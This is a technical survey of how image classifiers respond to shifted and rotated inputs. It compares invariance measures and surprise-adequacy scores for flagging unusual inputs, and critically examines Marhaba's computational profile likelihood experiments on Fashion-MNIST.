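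Quiroga and colleagues used the original image position and 24 shifts, of 5%, 10% and 15% in each of eight directions. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly varied augmentation. The ratio fell as augmentation increased, mostly in the dense layers and only occasionally in the last convolutional ones. An older measure, based on how often a unit exceeds a threshold, did not show this trend and often showed less invariance after augmentation. The fall in the ratio mostly in the dense layers agrees with what Myburgh and colleagues found about where small networks acquire their invariance. Because the ratio compares each unit with itself, the number of units in a layer does not distort it in the same way.

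They also trained 30 copies of the network from different random starting weights. Each layer's average invariance hardly differed between copies, although it depended on the dataset and the type of transformation. The pattern across layers mostly settled within one or two passes through the training data. A single trained network can therefore fairly represent others with the same design, at least for networks this small.

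If every picture shows a centred object on black, units that cover the border of the image produce almost the same output for all of them. A shift can bring part of the object into their receptive fields and cause a response that the original images never produced. Quiroga and colleagues note that the variance across images may then be close to zero while the variance across shifts is not, which makes the ratio very large. Even a moderate response from such a unit is highly unusual compared with the training data.

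The ratio also depends on the comparison group. If a unit separates shirts from sandals, its variance across all images is large, and the change in activation from a shift may be small relative to it. The variance among shirts alone is smaller, so the same change can be large relative to that. Quiroga and colleagues include a class-conditional version of their measures for this kind of comparison.

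### Predicting the change from gradients

For a small shift, calculus gives an estimate of the change without running the network on the shifted image. The gradient of an output f with respect to pixel i, written g(i), is the rate at which f changes when that pixel gets brighter. If s(i) is the slope of the brightness at pixel i, a shift of a pixels to the right changes the pixel by about −a · s(i). Adding up the effects gives

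f(Tx) − f(x) ≈ −a · Σ g(i) · s(i).

The change is therefore large where strong edges fall on pixels the network is sensitive to. A uniform background contributes nothing because its slope is zero.

*Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) extended this to random shifts in both directions. Let P be the sum of g(i) · s(i) for horizontal slopes and Q the same sum for vertical slopes. If the horizontal and vertical shifts each have a standard deviation of σ pixels, the output has a standard deviation of about σ · √(P² + Q²). With P = 3, Q = 4 and σ = 0.5, the output's standard deviation is about 2.5. All the values of g can be computed with one backward pass through the network, the same kind used in training.

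The approximation assumes that the slopes and the network's gradients stay constant as the image shifts. In the row 0 0 3 6 9 9, the fourth pixel, x(4), is 6, so a unit that computes ReLU(2 · x(4) − 10) outputs 2. The gradient g is 2 and the slope is 3, so the predicted change is −6a.

| Shift in pixels | Fourth pixel | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
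| 0.5 | 4.5 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | −6 | −2 |

The prediction is exact until the shift reaches a third of a pixel, where the ReLU output reaches zero and stays there. Max pooling can cause a similar failure when a different position becomes the maximum. The approximation can also fail in the image itself. For a shift of three pixels, extrapolating the slope gives a brightness of −3, but the actual value is 0.

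Rodner and colleagues tested the estimate on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier that they had adapted to recognise 200 species of birds. They applied each perturbation ten times per image and compared the actual spread of the outputs with the estimated spread. The two correlated strongly for small perturbations, but the correlation weakened with heavier pixel noise. They report no such weakening for shifts, but their largest setting was a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Most shifts at that setting are shorter than the diagonal shift of three pixels that Marhaba applied to clothing images. Their result therefore supports the estimate for small shifts but provides little evidence about larger ones.

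*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) develops the same idea for infinitely small transformations. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a function begins to violate a symmetry. For an output that should be invariant to shifts, it reduces to the product of gradients above. It obeys the chain rule, so the total error can be split into contributions from individual layers, and distances between activations don't give this breakdown. Because the derivative is a local measure, it can be zero at a shift of zero even if the network violates the symmetry after a shift of a whole pixel.

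### When the label changes

In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) tested how far an image can be transformed before a network's prediction changes. They shifted, rotated, scaled and recoloured ImageNet pictures and ran them through AlexNet and a deep ResNet. For each class, they plotted average accuracy and average softmax output against the size of the change. The two networks behaved similarly. Predictions were stable up to a threshold and failed beyond it, and the threshold depended on both the class and the transformation.

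The effect of rotation depends on the object's shape. The output for an orange stayed constant at every angle, while the probability for objects with an axis of symmetry fell and then recovered at 180 degrees. Bunne and colleagues also trained an extra module to find the largest affine transformations that left AlexNet's predictions correct. The module learned to zoom out, and never zoomed in strongly or rotated a picture by more than a few degrees.

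These thresholds describe the average picture of a class, and an average can hide changes in both directions. When Rodner and colleagues mirrored the bird pictures from left to right, AlexNet's accuracy stayed at 62.56%, yet the label changed for 14% of the images. As many pictures went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others moved from one wrong species to another. Random shifts with a standard deviation of up to 16 pixels also left accuracy almost unchanged, but this doesn't show that the individual labels stayed the same, let alone the activations. Some ImageNet photographs change label after a shift of a single pixel, so a class threshold may not hold for an individual image.

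### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, distinguish movement of a feature map from loss of information. For a given layer, they put the activations in a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each channel of each image. They build a second matrix in the same way from transformed copies of the images. After discarding minor directions of variation, they look for weighted sums of positions in the first matrix that correlate most closely with weighted sums of positions in the second.

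The average correlation is the equivariance score. It stays high if the information is preserved, even if it moves to other positions. The invariance score also requires both sums to use similar weights, so it falls when the response moves. In a test on the feature maps of a single convolutional layer, geometric transformations left the equivariance score above 0.85 but sharply reduced the invariance score, as expected from the definitions.

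They then compared several pretrained ImageNet networks, including two that do not rely on convolution in the usual way. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. An MLP-Mixer also uses patches, but alternates between dense layers that mix positions and dense layers that mix channels.

| Network | Equivariance, early to late layers | Invariance |
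|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | low in the middle, 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to about 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then 0.09 |

The convolutional network starts out almost equivariant and gradually loses spatial information, gaining a little invariance near the end. The transformer doesn't start out almost equivariant, and it gains hardly any invariance. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, augmentation raised both equivariance and invariance. In its deepest layer, equivariance rose from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41.

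Lin and colleagues combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image and scale changes of up to 10%, so the scores do not isolate the effect of a shift. The networks in the table also come from papers published between 2016 and 2021. When Lin and colleagues removed the transformer's positional encoding, the signal that marks where each patch belongs, its average equivariance fell from 0.56 to 0.47. They did not retrain the network, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the network.

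Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, note that the SEIS equivariance score drops if a transformation also mixes the channels, even when no information is lost. They propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the images in a set are to one another before and after the transformation. If a layer only rearranges its activations, those similarities stay the same and CKA equals 1. In most of their tests, which used rotations, augmentation raised CKA in the final layer of convolutional networks, transformers and other designs.

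However, CKA does not detect aliasing, which is a serious limitation for studying shifts. Schlesinger and colleagues measured equivariance error directly. Subsampling a feature map without blurring raised the error from 0.134 to 0.217, while blurring before subsampling reduced it to 0.153. A CKA close to 1 therefore cannot show that a subsampled layer handles one-pixel shifts correctly.

Vision transformers also sample the image on a grid, since they divide it into patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels move the content by whole patches. The image can therefore align with the grid in 256 different ways. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of alignment by shifting the image to different alignments, computing the features, and moving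 them back to the original coordinates. Moving them back removes the expected movement with the image, so the variance across alignments at each pixel indicates how much the features depend on the grid.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports how shifts affect the output of XCiT-Nano, a small transformer with an ImageNet accuracy of 70.4%. The predicted label stayed the same for 83.7% of images after a random cyclic shift by whole pixels, and for 82.0% with half-pixel shifts. Accuracy falls to 50.9% if an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly at every whole-pixel shift tested. Cyclic shifts remove no content, so missing content cannot explain the drop, though the seam where opposite edges meet may account for part of it.

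## How a surprise score compares activations with a class

The measurements so far compare an image with shifted copies of itself. In use, a classifier receives a single image without the unshifted original. A surprise score therefore compares the image's activations with those of the training images in one class.

The idea comes from software testing, where engineers check how much of a program's code their tests execute. Early versions for neural networks counted the units whose activations exceeded a threshold. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that such counts describe a whole set of test images and give little information about each one. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, gives every image its own score. They thought a good test image should be surprising enough to expose errors but still relevant to the task, unlike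 a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. They therefore did not treat a high score as a fault.

### Two forms of surprise adequacy

Let a(x) be the activations that a chosen layer produces for image x. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare a(x) only with the activations for training images that the network assigns to the same class as x. The score is class-conditional because an image can be unusual for a shirt without being unusual for clothing in general.

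The likelihood-based form, LSA, estimates how densely the training activations lie around a(x). It uses kernel density estimation, which centres a small bell-shaped curve K on the activations of each training image and averages the heights of these curves at a(x):

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(a(x) − a(t)),

LSA(x) = −log f(x).

The sum runs over the n training images t of the class. Suppose the layer has one unit, three training images give it activations of 1, 2 and 3, and K is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 2 has a density of 0.29 and scores 1.2. An activation of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and scores 6.5. With many units, the calculation can fail if some hardly vary, so Kim and colleagues drop units whose variance over the training set is below a chosen limit.

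The distance-based form, DSA, needs only two training images. Let t₁ be the training image of the predicted class whose activations are closest to a(x), and t₂ the training image of any other class closest to t₁. Then

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖.

If a new shirt is 3 away from the nearest training shirt, and that training shirt is 6 away from the nearest training dress, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. If the dress is only 2 away from the training shirt, the score is 3/2 = 1.5, because a distance of 3 is large where the two classes are close together.

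A single outlier among the training images can distort DSA, because a new image close to it gets a low score even if it is far from the rest of the outlier's class. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes this problem and proposes comparing new images only with the least surprising training images of each class. LSA needs this less because one outlier adds little density.

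*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) is a larger evaluation, published five years after the original proposal. On datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, the classifiers were less accurate on the test images with the highest scores than on those with the lowest. Among the high-scoring images for networks that steer a car, many were badly distorted, but some had only a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. A high score can therefore come from a change that leaves the scene recognisable.

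### Computational profile likelihood, step by step

In *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases* (2021), Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues introduced the score that Marhaba later applied to shifted images of clothing. They had found that activations do not follow a normal distribution, and that with ReLU the distributions were highly skewed and sparse. They therefore described each unit's activations with a histogram, which can take any shape. Marhaba named the score computational profile likelihood (CPL). For a class k, the calculation goes as follows.

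1. Run the training images of class k through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and record the activations of the penultimate layer.
2. For each unit, compute the standard deviation of its activation over these images, and divide the range of activations into bins one standard deviation wide, starting from zero.
3. Set the probability of each bin to the share of images whose activation falls into it. Give empty bins a very low floor probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.
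4. For a new image y, look up the probability pᵢ of the bin that contains the activation of unit i, and add up over all units: CPL(y, k) = −Σ log pᵢ.
5. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of CPL over the training images from the first step. Flag the new image if (CPL(y, k) − m) / s exceeds a threshold. Marhaba tried thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 3.

If a unit outputs 0 for eight of ten training images and 5 for the other two, its standard deviation is 2. The first bin then runs from 0 to 2 and has a probability of 0.8, while the bin from 4 to 6 has a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, a new activation of 0 adds 0.22 to the score, and so does an activation of 1.9, because it falls in the same bin. An activation of 5 adds 1.61. An activation of 3 adds far more because it falls in the empty bin from 2 to 4, even though it lies between two values that occurred in training. With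 about 6,000 training images per class, gaps inside the usual range should be rarer, but the score can still jump when an activation crosses from one bin to the next.

The score adds up many small contributions. Suppose a shift moves 50 units from a bin with probability 0.38 to one with probability 0.02. Each unit then adds ln(0.38/0.02), or about 2.94, and together they add about 147. Merlo and colleagues measured standard deviations of CPL between 115 and 208 for the ten clothing classes, so these 50 units would raise the image's score by roughly one standard deviation. For trousers, with a standard deviation of 142, about 145 of the 1,024 units in the LeNet variant's penultimate layer would have to change in this way to lift an average image to the threshold of 3.

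As a check, Merlo and colleagues ran 60,000 images of random pixels through the network. It classified 47,203 of them as shirts, but the average CPL of those images was 4.7 standard deviations above the mean for training shirts. The score can therefore detect images that don't resemble clothing, even though the network has to assign them to some class.

The thresholds are less strict than they sound. The table compares the share of unaltered images that Marhaba's ten networks flagged on average with the share that would exceed each threshold if CPL were normally distributed.

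| Threshold | Training images | Test images | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.2% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

High scores are more common than a normal distribution would predict, especially above the threshold of 3. At that threshold, the networks also flagged three times as many test images as training images, although both came from the same collection. Rates for shifted images should therefore be compared with the rate for test images, not the lower rate for the training images used to build the histograms.

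### What the construction assumes

CPL gives each unit its own histogram and multiplies the probabilities, while LSA compares whole lists of activations. Marhaba overstates the difference by describing surprise adequacy as relying on a Gaussian distribution and presenting CPL as a non-parametric, class-based alternative. LSA's Gaussian kernel fixes the shape of the small curve around each training image, but the average of these curves can take almost any shape. Kim and colleagues also computed LSA separately for each class.

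Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the units vary independently. If the 50 units in the example always moved together, the probability that all of them are in their rare bins would be 0.02, the same as for one unit. The score should then rise by 2.94, but CPL would add 147. Merlo and colleagues used a single layer partly because its units are more independent of those in earlier layers, but this choice doesn't address dependence within the layer.

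Their figures suggest that this dependence is strong. If all 1,024 units were independent and behaved like the unit with eight zeros and two fives, the mean CPL would be about 512 and the standard deviation about 18. The measured means are similar, between 437 and 595, but the standard deviations are at least six times as large. The comparison is rough because real units differ and rare bins widen the spread. It also assumes that the network was the LeNet variant, as Marhaba's account of the early experiments implies. Still, independent units would be unlikely to produce such a wide spread.

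Dividing by the class's standard deviation corrects for some of this. If a single cause, such as the brightness of the garment, often moves many units together in the training images, the scores of those images spread more widely, which raises the threshold. The correction works only for causes that vary in training. Garments scaled to fill the frame vary little in position, so the threshold hardly accounts for shifts, which can move many units at once.

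The floor probability has a similar one-sided effect. If the 50 units move from bins with probability 0.38 into empty ones, they add 412 to the score with a floor of 0.0001 and 642 with a floor of 0.000001. Neither Marhaba nor Merlo and colleagues report the value they used. Activations from the training images used to build the histograms can never fall into an empty bin, so the floor doesn't affect those images' scores or the threshold. A lower floor would therefore flag more new images but no more of these training images. This may also explain part of the gap between training and test images in the table.

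The floor also caps the contribution of any activation outside the range that occurred in training, so a unit one bin beyond the range adds as much as a unit twenty bins beyond it. CPL therefore measures how many units are outside their usual ranges better than it measures how far outside they are.

Units that hardly vary cause another problem because their bins are very narrow. If a unit's standard deviation over the training images is 0.001, a change of 0.01 moves it ten bins, probably into an empty one, even if the class scores don't change noticeably. Merlo and colleagues don't describe a filter for such units. Kim and colleagues (2023) tested one for surprise adequacy on CIFAR-10, using adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random adversarial image ranks above a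 random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. For one simple attack, LSA reached 61% with all 128 units of a layer and 71% without the 57 that varied least.

The thesis also contains a slip in the formula for the threshold test. The formula divides CPL by the standard deviation without first subtracting the mean, although the text describes thresholds as standard deviations above the mean. In the data of Merlo and colleagues, each class's mean CPL is between 2.2 and 4.8 times its standard deviation. Without the subtraction, a training image with the average CPL for its class would exceed the threshold of 1.5 in every class, and the threshold of 3 in six of the ten. The networks flagged only 8.2% and 1.4% of the training images at these thresholds, so Marhaba almost certainly subtracted the mean.

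### The true class and the predicted class

A more serious ambiguity is which class CPL compares an image with. The thesis defines the score for the class that the network predicts, but describes the threshold test as a comparison with the image's true class, which is not available when the monitor is in use.

Suppose the network mistakes a shifted shirt for a bag. Its activations may be typical of a bag, in which case comparing them with the predicted class gives a low score and the error goes undetected. Comparing them with the true class will probably give a high score, because the activations fit a bag better than a shirt. Detection rates based on the true class can therefore make errors look easier to catch than they would be in practice.

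An experiment by Merlo and colleagues shows how much the score can depend on the predicted class. They rotated training images until the network misclassified them, then computed CPL for the wrongly predicted class. Images misclassified as trousers scored on average eight standard deviations above the mean for training trousers. Images misclassified as sandals scored on average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for training sandals. A threshold of 3 would flag most of the images misclassified as trousers but miss most of those misclassified as sandals.

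When the prediction is correct, both comparisons use the same class, so the ambiguity does not affect the finding that about half of the correctly classified images in the three-pixel test exceeded the threshold. It does affect rates that include misclassified images, which make up more than half of that test.

### How other detection scores differ

The simplest way to look for doubtful predictions is to check softmax confidence, the largest probability the network outputs. This requires no stored training data. Marhaba cites earlier work in which confidence tended to be lower for wrong predictions, but also cases where networks gave very high-confidence predictions for images that people could not recognise.

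Confidence can rise as activations become more unusual. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave a largest probability of 0.67. If every penultimate activation doubles and the last layer has no added constants, the scores become 4, 2 and 0 and the largest probability rises to 0.87, though the activations may now lie far outside their range in training. Confidence also stays the same when a change adds the same amount to every class score, as in the earlier example with shirts and sandals. An ordinary image near the boundary between two classes can have low confidence and an unremarkable CPL.

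Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list of activations lies from the class mean, taking into account which units usually vary together:

M(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the training activations for the class and C their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Kim and colleagues (2023) use this distance as a third form of surprise adequacy. (Their printed formula has C instead of its inverse, although their estimate of the computing cost includes inverting the matrix.)

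If two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both activations are 1, the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.03. If one activation is 1 and the other is −1, the distance is about 4.5, because the units usually move together. CPL gives both cases the same score if each unit's histogram is symmetric about zero. CPL can therefore overstate how surprising it is when many units move together, and it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

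A plain nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image to the closest training image in activation space. DSA also divides this by the distance to another class. Both scores compare the new image directly with training images, so neither assumes a shape for the distribution, but the search takes longer as the training set grows.

| Score | Reference | Unusual combination of ordinary values | Activations far outside the training range |
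|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | none | matters only if it changes the probabilities | confidence may rise |
| LSA | density of whole lists | raises the score | score keeps rising |
| DSA | nearest images inside and outside the class | raises the score | score usually keeps rising |
| Mahalanobis distance | class mean and covariance | raises the score if it breaks a correlation | score keeps rising |
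| CPL | one histogram per unit | has no effect | score levels off at the floor |

CPL has the practical advantage that, after training, it needs only the histograms and one look-up per unit, without searching the training set or inverting a matrix. The alternatives can be slow. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Kim and colleagues needed about 1,805 seconds to compute DSA for the test set, 325 for LSA and 16 for the Mahalanobis form. Using a random tenth of the training images cut the time for DSA to 135 seconds and changed the ranking of the test images only a little.

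Different scores can rank the same images differently. Kim and colleagues compared LSA with the Mahalanobis form on six networks and found similar rankings on all of them, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.94. DSA's rankings were close to LSA's on three of four classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.10. Neither ranking was clearly better there. LSA detected one type of adversarial image almost perfectly, at 99.6%, while DSA reached 65.6%. On another type, LSA was no better than guessing and DSA reached 79.9%. A score that works well on one kind of altered image may fail on another, so good results on adversarial images do not guarantee good results on shifted ones.

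The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of score. Weiss and colleagues cite a case from the original work in which the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when the score used a different layer of the same network. Marhaba chose the penultimate layer partly because the original paper had found the final layers more effective on MNIST, but acknowledges that the opposite held for CIFAR-10. In the later evaluation, Kim and colleagues found the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 cases. For shifted images, an early convolutional layer would be a poor choice for any score that compares units one by one, because its activations move with the image.

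Other researchers have used surprise adequacy more often as a baseline than as a tool in their own work. By January 2021, Weiss and colleagues could find 15 papers that used it in an experiment. Seven of these compared it with a new technique, which did better. This is weak evidence against surprise adequacy, because researchers usually choose the comparison for their own method, and most of these papers tested other uses, such as deciding which images to label first. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) provides stronger evidence from the camera maker Axis Communications, which had no method of its own to promote. A team there compared surprise adequacy with several other metrics and chose one of the others.

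Weiss and colleagues also trained the same model repeatedly on MNIST and found that surprise adequacy can be highly sensitive to random elements of training, such as the starting weights. Quiroga and colleagues, by contrast, found that layer averages were stable across 30 copies of a network. A layer's average can stay the same even when its individual units have different roles, and a surprise score depends on those units. Marhaba trained the LeNet variant five times, with different starting weights and different random selections of training images. At the threshold of 3, the five networks flagged between 4.0% and 4.4% of their test images, but networks with similar rates could still flag different images.

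## How the surprise score grows with the size of the shift

Merlo and colleagues first tested CPL on a single network, using rotations but not shifts. Marhaba, a member of the group, later repeated the experiments with more networks and added shifts of up to 15 pixels. The surprise score rises steeply within the first few pixels. It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from position alone, because a larger shift also pushes more of the garment out of the picture.

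### Ten networks and eight shifts

Marhaba trained ten small networks on the same 60,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Each has one to three convolutional layers, one or two max-pooling layers, and a flatten-and-dense head, with 128 to 1,024 units in the penultimate layer. Four use dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network depends less on any single unit. Marhaba also tested the five retrained copies of the LeNet variant. The thesis mentions no data augmentation, so the training images probably showed each garment only in its original position.

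Marhaba then moved the training images by d pixels along both axes, where d was an odd number from 1 to 15. Because the movement is diagonal, a shift with d = 3 moves the image 4.2 pixels. The table gives the results at a threshold of three standard deviations, with accuracy averaged over the ten networks. The second column gives the share of the frame that a shift with blank fill pushes out of view, calculated as 1 − ((28 − d)/28)².

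| d | Frame out of view | Accuracy | Flagged, average of ten networks | Flagged, lowest and highest network | Flagged, average of five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% and 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 7% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 5.4% and 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 44.1% | 57.1% | 41.7% and 71.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 14.1% | 63.3% | 38.3% and 78.6% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 44% | 8.9% | 65.0% | 34.7% and 90.5% | 82.1% |
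| 9 | 54% | 6.4% | 68.2% | 37.0% and 96.7% | 90.7% |
| 11 | 63% | 8.1% | 70.7% | 29.1% and 98.9% | 97.3% |
| 13 | 71% | 10.4% | 69.7% | 24.8% and 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 15 | 78% | 12.4% | 65.2% | 17.1% and 99.7% | 98.2% |

The 1.4% in the top row is the share of the same images flagged before the shift. The 4.3% for test images is a fairer baseline, because neither the test images nor the shifted images were used to build the histograms. The share flagged is roughly twice that baseline after a one-pixel shift and 13 times after a three-pixel shift.

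Most of the rise occurs between shifts of one and three pixels, where the share of images flagged rises by 48 percentage points and accuracy falls by 46. Between three and five pixels, accuracy falls by another 30 points, but the share flagged rises by only 6.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain why the average levels off. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, the curve is higher but has the same shape. The networks flagged 22.1% of images at d = 1, 78.1% at d = 3 and 86.4% at d = 15, compared with 12.1% of test images.

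With ten equally common classes, a network that gave every image the same label would be right 10% of the time. At d = 9, accuracy is only 6.4%, so the networks' errors must be systematic. At larger shifts, accuracy climbs back to 12.4%. By then, only a 13-by-13 piece of the original picture is still in view, and many pieces probably show too little of the garment to identify it.

### Why the networks diverge

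At d = 15, one network flagged 17.1% of the images and another 99.7%. The average of 65.2% therefore describes neither of them well.

The lowest figures in the table also show that the score doesn't always grow with the shift. Every network flagged at least 41.7% of the images at d = 3, but one flagged only 17.1% at d = 15, a drop of at least 24.6 percentage points. The average over ten networks levels off because some networks approach 100% while at least one declines.

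The five copies of the LeNet variant behave much more regularly. Their average rises at every step up to d = 13, and at d = 15 all five flag between 96.8% and 99.8% of the shifted images. They differ most at d = 5, where the range is 58.8% to 77.3%. The copies differ in their starting weights and training images, so these factors cannot account for a gap as wide as the one between the ten networks, and the design of the network must matter more. The thesis reports only averages and extremes, so it is unclear which designs flag fewer images as the shift grows, and whether dropout, layer size or a second dense layer is responsible.

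One possible cause is the way CPL treats zeros. When most of the frame is blank, the filters respond in few places, and many penultimate units may output zero. Zero is also a common activation for ordinary images with ReLU, so each of these units may add little to the score. A nearly blank image could therefore get a low CPL without resembling clothing. In other networks, the constants learned in training may keep many units active even on a blank image, and this combination of activations may be rare for every class. Scoring a completely blank image in each network would test this explanation, but the thesis doesn't report doing this.

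### Differences between classes

Marhaba describes how shifts affect individual classes in only one copy of the LeNet variant, and mostly through plots. The clearest numbers concern T-shirts that the network mistook for shirts after a shift. Marhaba looked for the CPL value that best separates these T-shirts from the training shirts, where the share of training shirts below the value equals the share of misclassified T-shirts above it.

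At d = 3, the dividing value was 673, with 84.6% of each group on the correct side. It rose to 912 at d = 7, 1,138 at d = 11 and 1,160 at d = 15, and the share on the correct side rose to 97.4%, 99.5% and 99.6%. The dividing value barely rises after 11 pixels because the groups hardly overlap by then. It then depends mainly on the few training shirts with the highest scores, so it is a poor measure of how much farther the shifted images move away.

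The scores of other classes separated from those of their training images at different rates. At d = 11, some misclassified T-shirts still scored within the range of the training images, while hardly any coats or ankle boots did. The T-shirts' scores also varied less than the boots' scores. After a one-pixel shift, few errors involved ankle boots and many involved coats or shirts.

The networks also favour certain wrong answers. Shifted T-shirts that lost their label mostly became dresses or shirts, and almost never trousers, pullovers, sandals or sneakers. (The thesis lists ankle boots among both the common and the rare predictions, so their share is unclear.)

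Marhaba gives more detailed figures for each class for rotated images, from the test that rotates each image until its predicted label changes. They include Cliff's delta, the probability that a random rotated image scores higher than a random training image, minus the probability that it scores lower. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every rotated image scores higher than every training image.

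| Class | Rotated against training images | Test against training images |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Sneakers | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ankle boots | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Coats | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pullovers | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Sandals | 0.26 | 0.14 |

For sandals, a delta of 0.26 means that a rotated image scores higher than a training image about 63% of the time. Ordinary test images of sandals already do so 57% of the time, so rotation adds little. For trousers, rotated images score higher over 99% of the time. The thesis prints its deltas with a minus sign because it subtracts in the other direction.

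Each image was turned by a different angle, so these values do not measure sensitivity to a fixed rotation. A class may have a larger delta partly because its images had to be turned further before the label changed.

### Rotation about the centre and about the corner

Rotations provide a useful comparison because Marhaba turned the images about two different points. Turning an image about its upper left corner is equivalent to turning it about its centre by the same angle and then shifting it. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the centre lies 19.1 pixels from the corner pixel. A turn by an angle θ therefore moves the centre by

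2 · 19.1 · sin(θ/2)

pixels. For 12 degrees this is 4.0 pixels, close to the 4.2 pixels of the shift with d = 3. The directions differ, since the corner turn moves the centre roughly at right angles to the diagonal along which Marhaba shifted the images.

The table pairs rotations and shifts of similar size. Accuracy and the share of images flagged are averages over the ten networks. The distances and the share of the frame out of view come from geometry, treating the frame as a plain square.

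| Change to the image | Movement of the centre | Frame out of view | Accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner turn, 4° | 1.3 pixels | 7% | 87.8% | 8.3% |
| Shift, d = 1 | 1.4 pixels | 7% | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| Centre turn, 12° | none | 9% | 80.0% | 12.0% |
| Corner turn, 12° | 4.0 pixels | 19% | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Shift, d = 3 | 4.2 pixels | 20% | 44.1% | 57.1% |
| Centre turn, 24° | none | 14% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
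| Corner turn, 24° | 7.9 pixels | 35% | 16.6% | 80.2% |
| Shift, d = 5 | 7.1 pixels | 33% | 14.1% | 63.3% |

At 12 degrees, turning the image about the corner instead of the centre raises the share of images flagged from 12.0% to 58.0%. A shift of similar length without rotation gives 57.1%. So at this angle, most of the surprise comes from the movement of the image and the loss of content that goes with it. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, because the corner turn and the shift push almost the same share of the frame out of view.

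The rotation itself contributes more at larger angles. When images are rotated by 24 degrees about the corner, 80.2% are flagged, compared with 63.3% for the shift with d = 5, which moves the centre by a similar distance. Rotating by 24 degrees about the centre, which leaves the centre in place, still results in 36.0% being flagged.

Comparing centre turns with shifts also shows that CPL measures something other than accuracy. A 24-degree turn and a shift with d = 3 both leave accuracy at about 44%, but 36.0% of the turned images are flagged, compared with 57.1% of the shifted ones. The gap is wider in the five copies of the LeNet variant, where the shift causes slightly fewer errors than the turn (41.5% accuracy compared with 38.3%) but more than twice as many images are flagged (48.7% compared with 18.6%).

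The average distance pixels move does not explain the gap, because a 24-degree rotation about the centre moves them 4.5 pixels on average, slightly more than the shift does. The rotation moves the corners, which usually contain only background, the most and hardly moves the middle of the picture. A shift moves every part of the garment by the same amount.

The share of images flagged also varies between networks when the images are rotated. As the rotation about the centre increases from 6 to 30 degrees, the average share flagged rises from 4.6% to 42.1% and accuracy falls from 92.8% to 32.3%. At 30 degrees, the share flagged is 6.8% for one network and 69.2% for another.

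### What else changes as the image moves

Loss of content is the most obvious complication. Marhaba does not state what fills the gap a shift leaves, but does note that corner turns eventually carry the whole image out of the frame. Pixels therefore do not reappear at the opposite edge in corner turns, and the shifts probably worked the same way.

The share of the frame out of view only roughly indicates how much of the garment is missing, because some garments have empty margins. Suppose a pair of trousers occupies the full height and the middle 14 columns. A shift with d = 3 cuts off 3 of its 28 rows, or 11%, and nothing at the side. The same shift cuts off 20% of a coat that fills the whole frame. At d = 15, both lose about 80%. Different margins may therefore account for some of the differences between classes at small shifts.

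In their earlier work, Merlo and colleagues avoided excessive changes by applying random settings of a transformation, looking at the results, and narrowing the range until the pictures kept their meaning for a person. The thesis describes no such limit for shifts. A high score at d = 1 or d = 3 can show that the network responds unusually to a garment that people still recognise. At d = 15, a high score may be correct, because most of the garment is gone.

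Kauderer-Abrams found that a network can be sensitive to position even when digits stay fully in view, so no content is lost. He didn't compute a surprise score, but CPL uses activations from the same kind of head.

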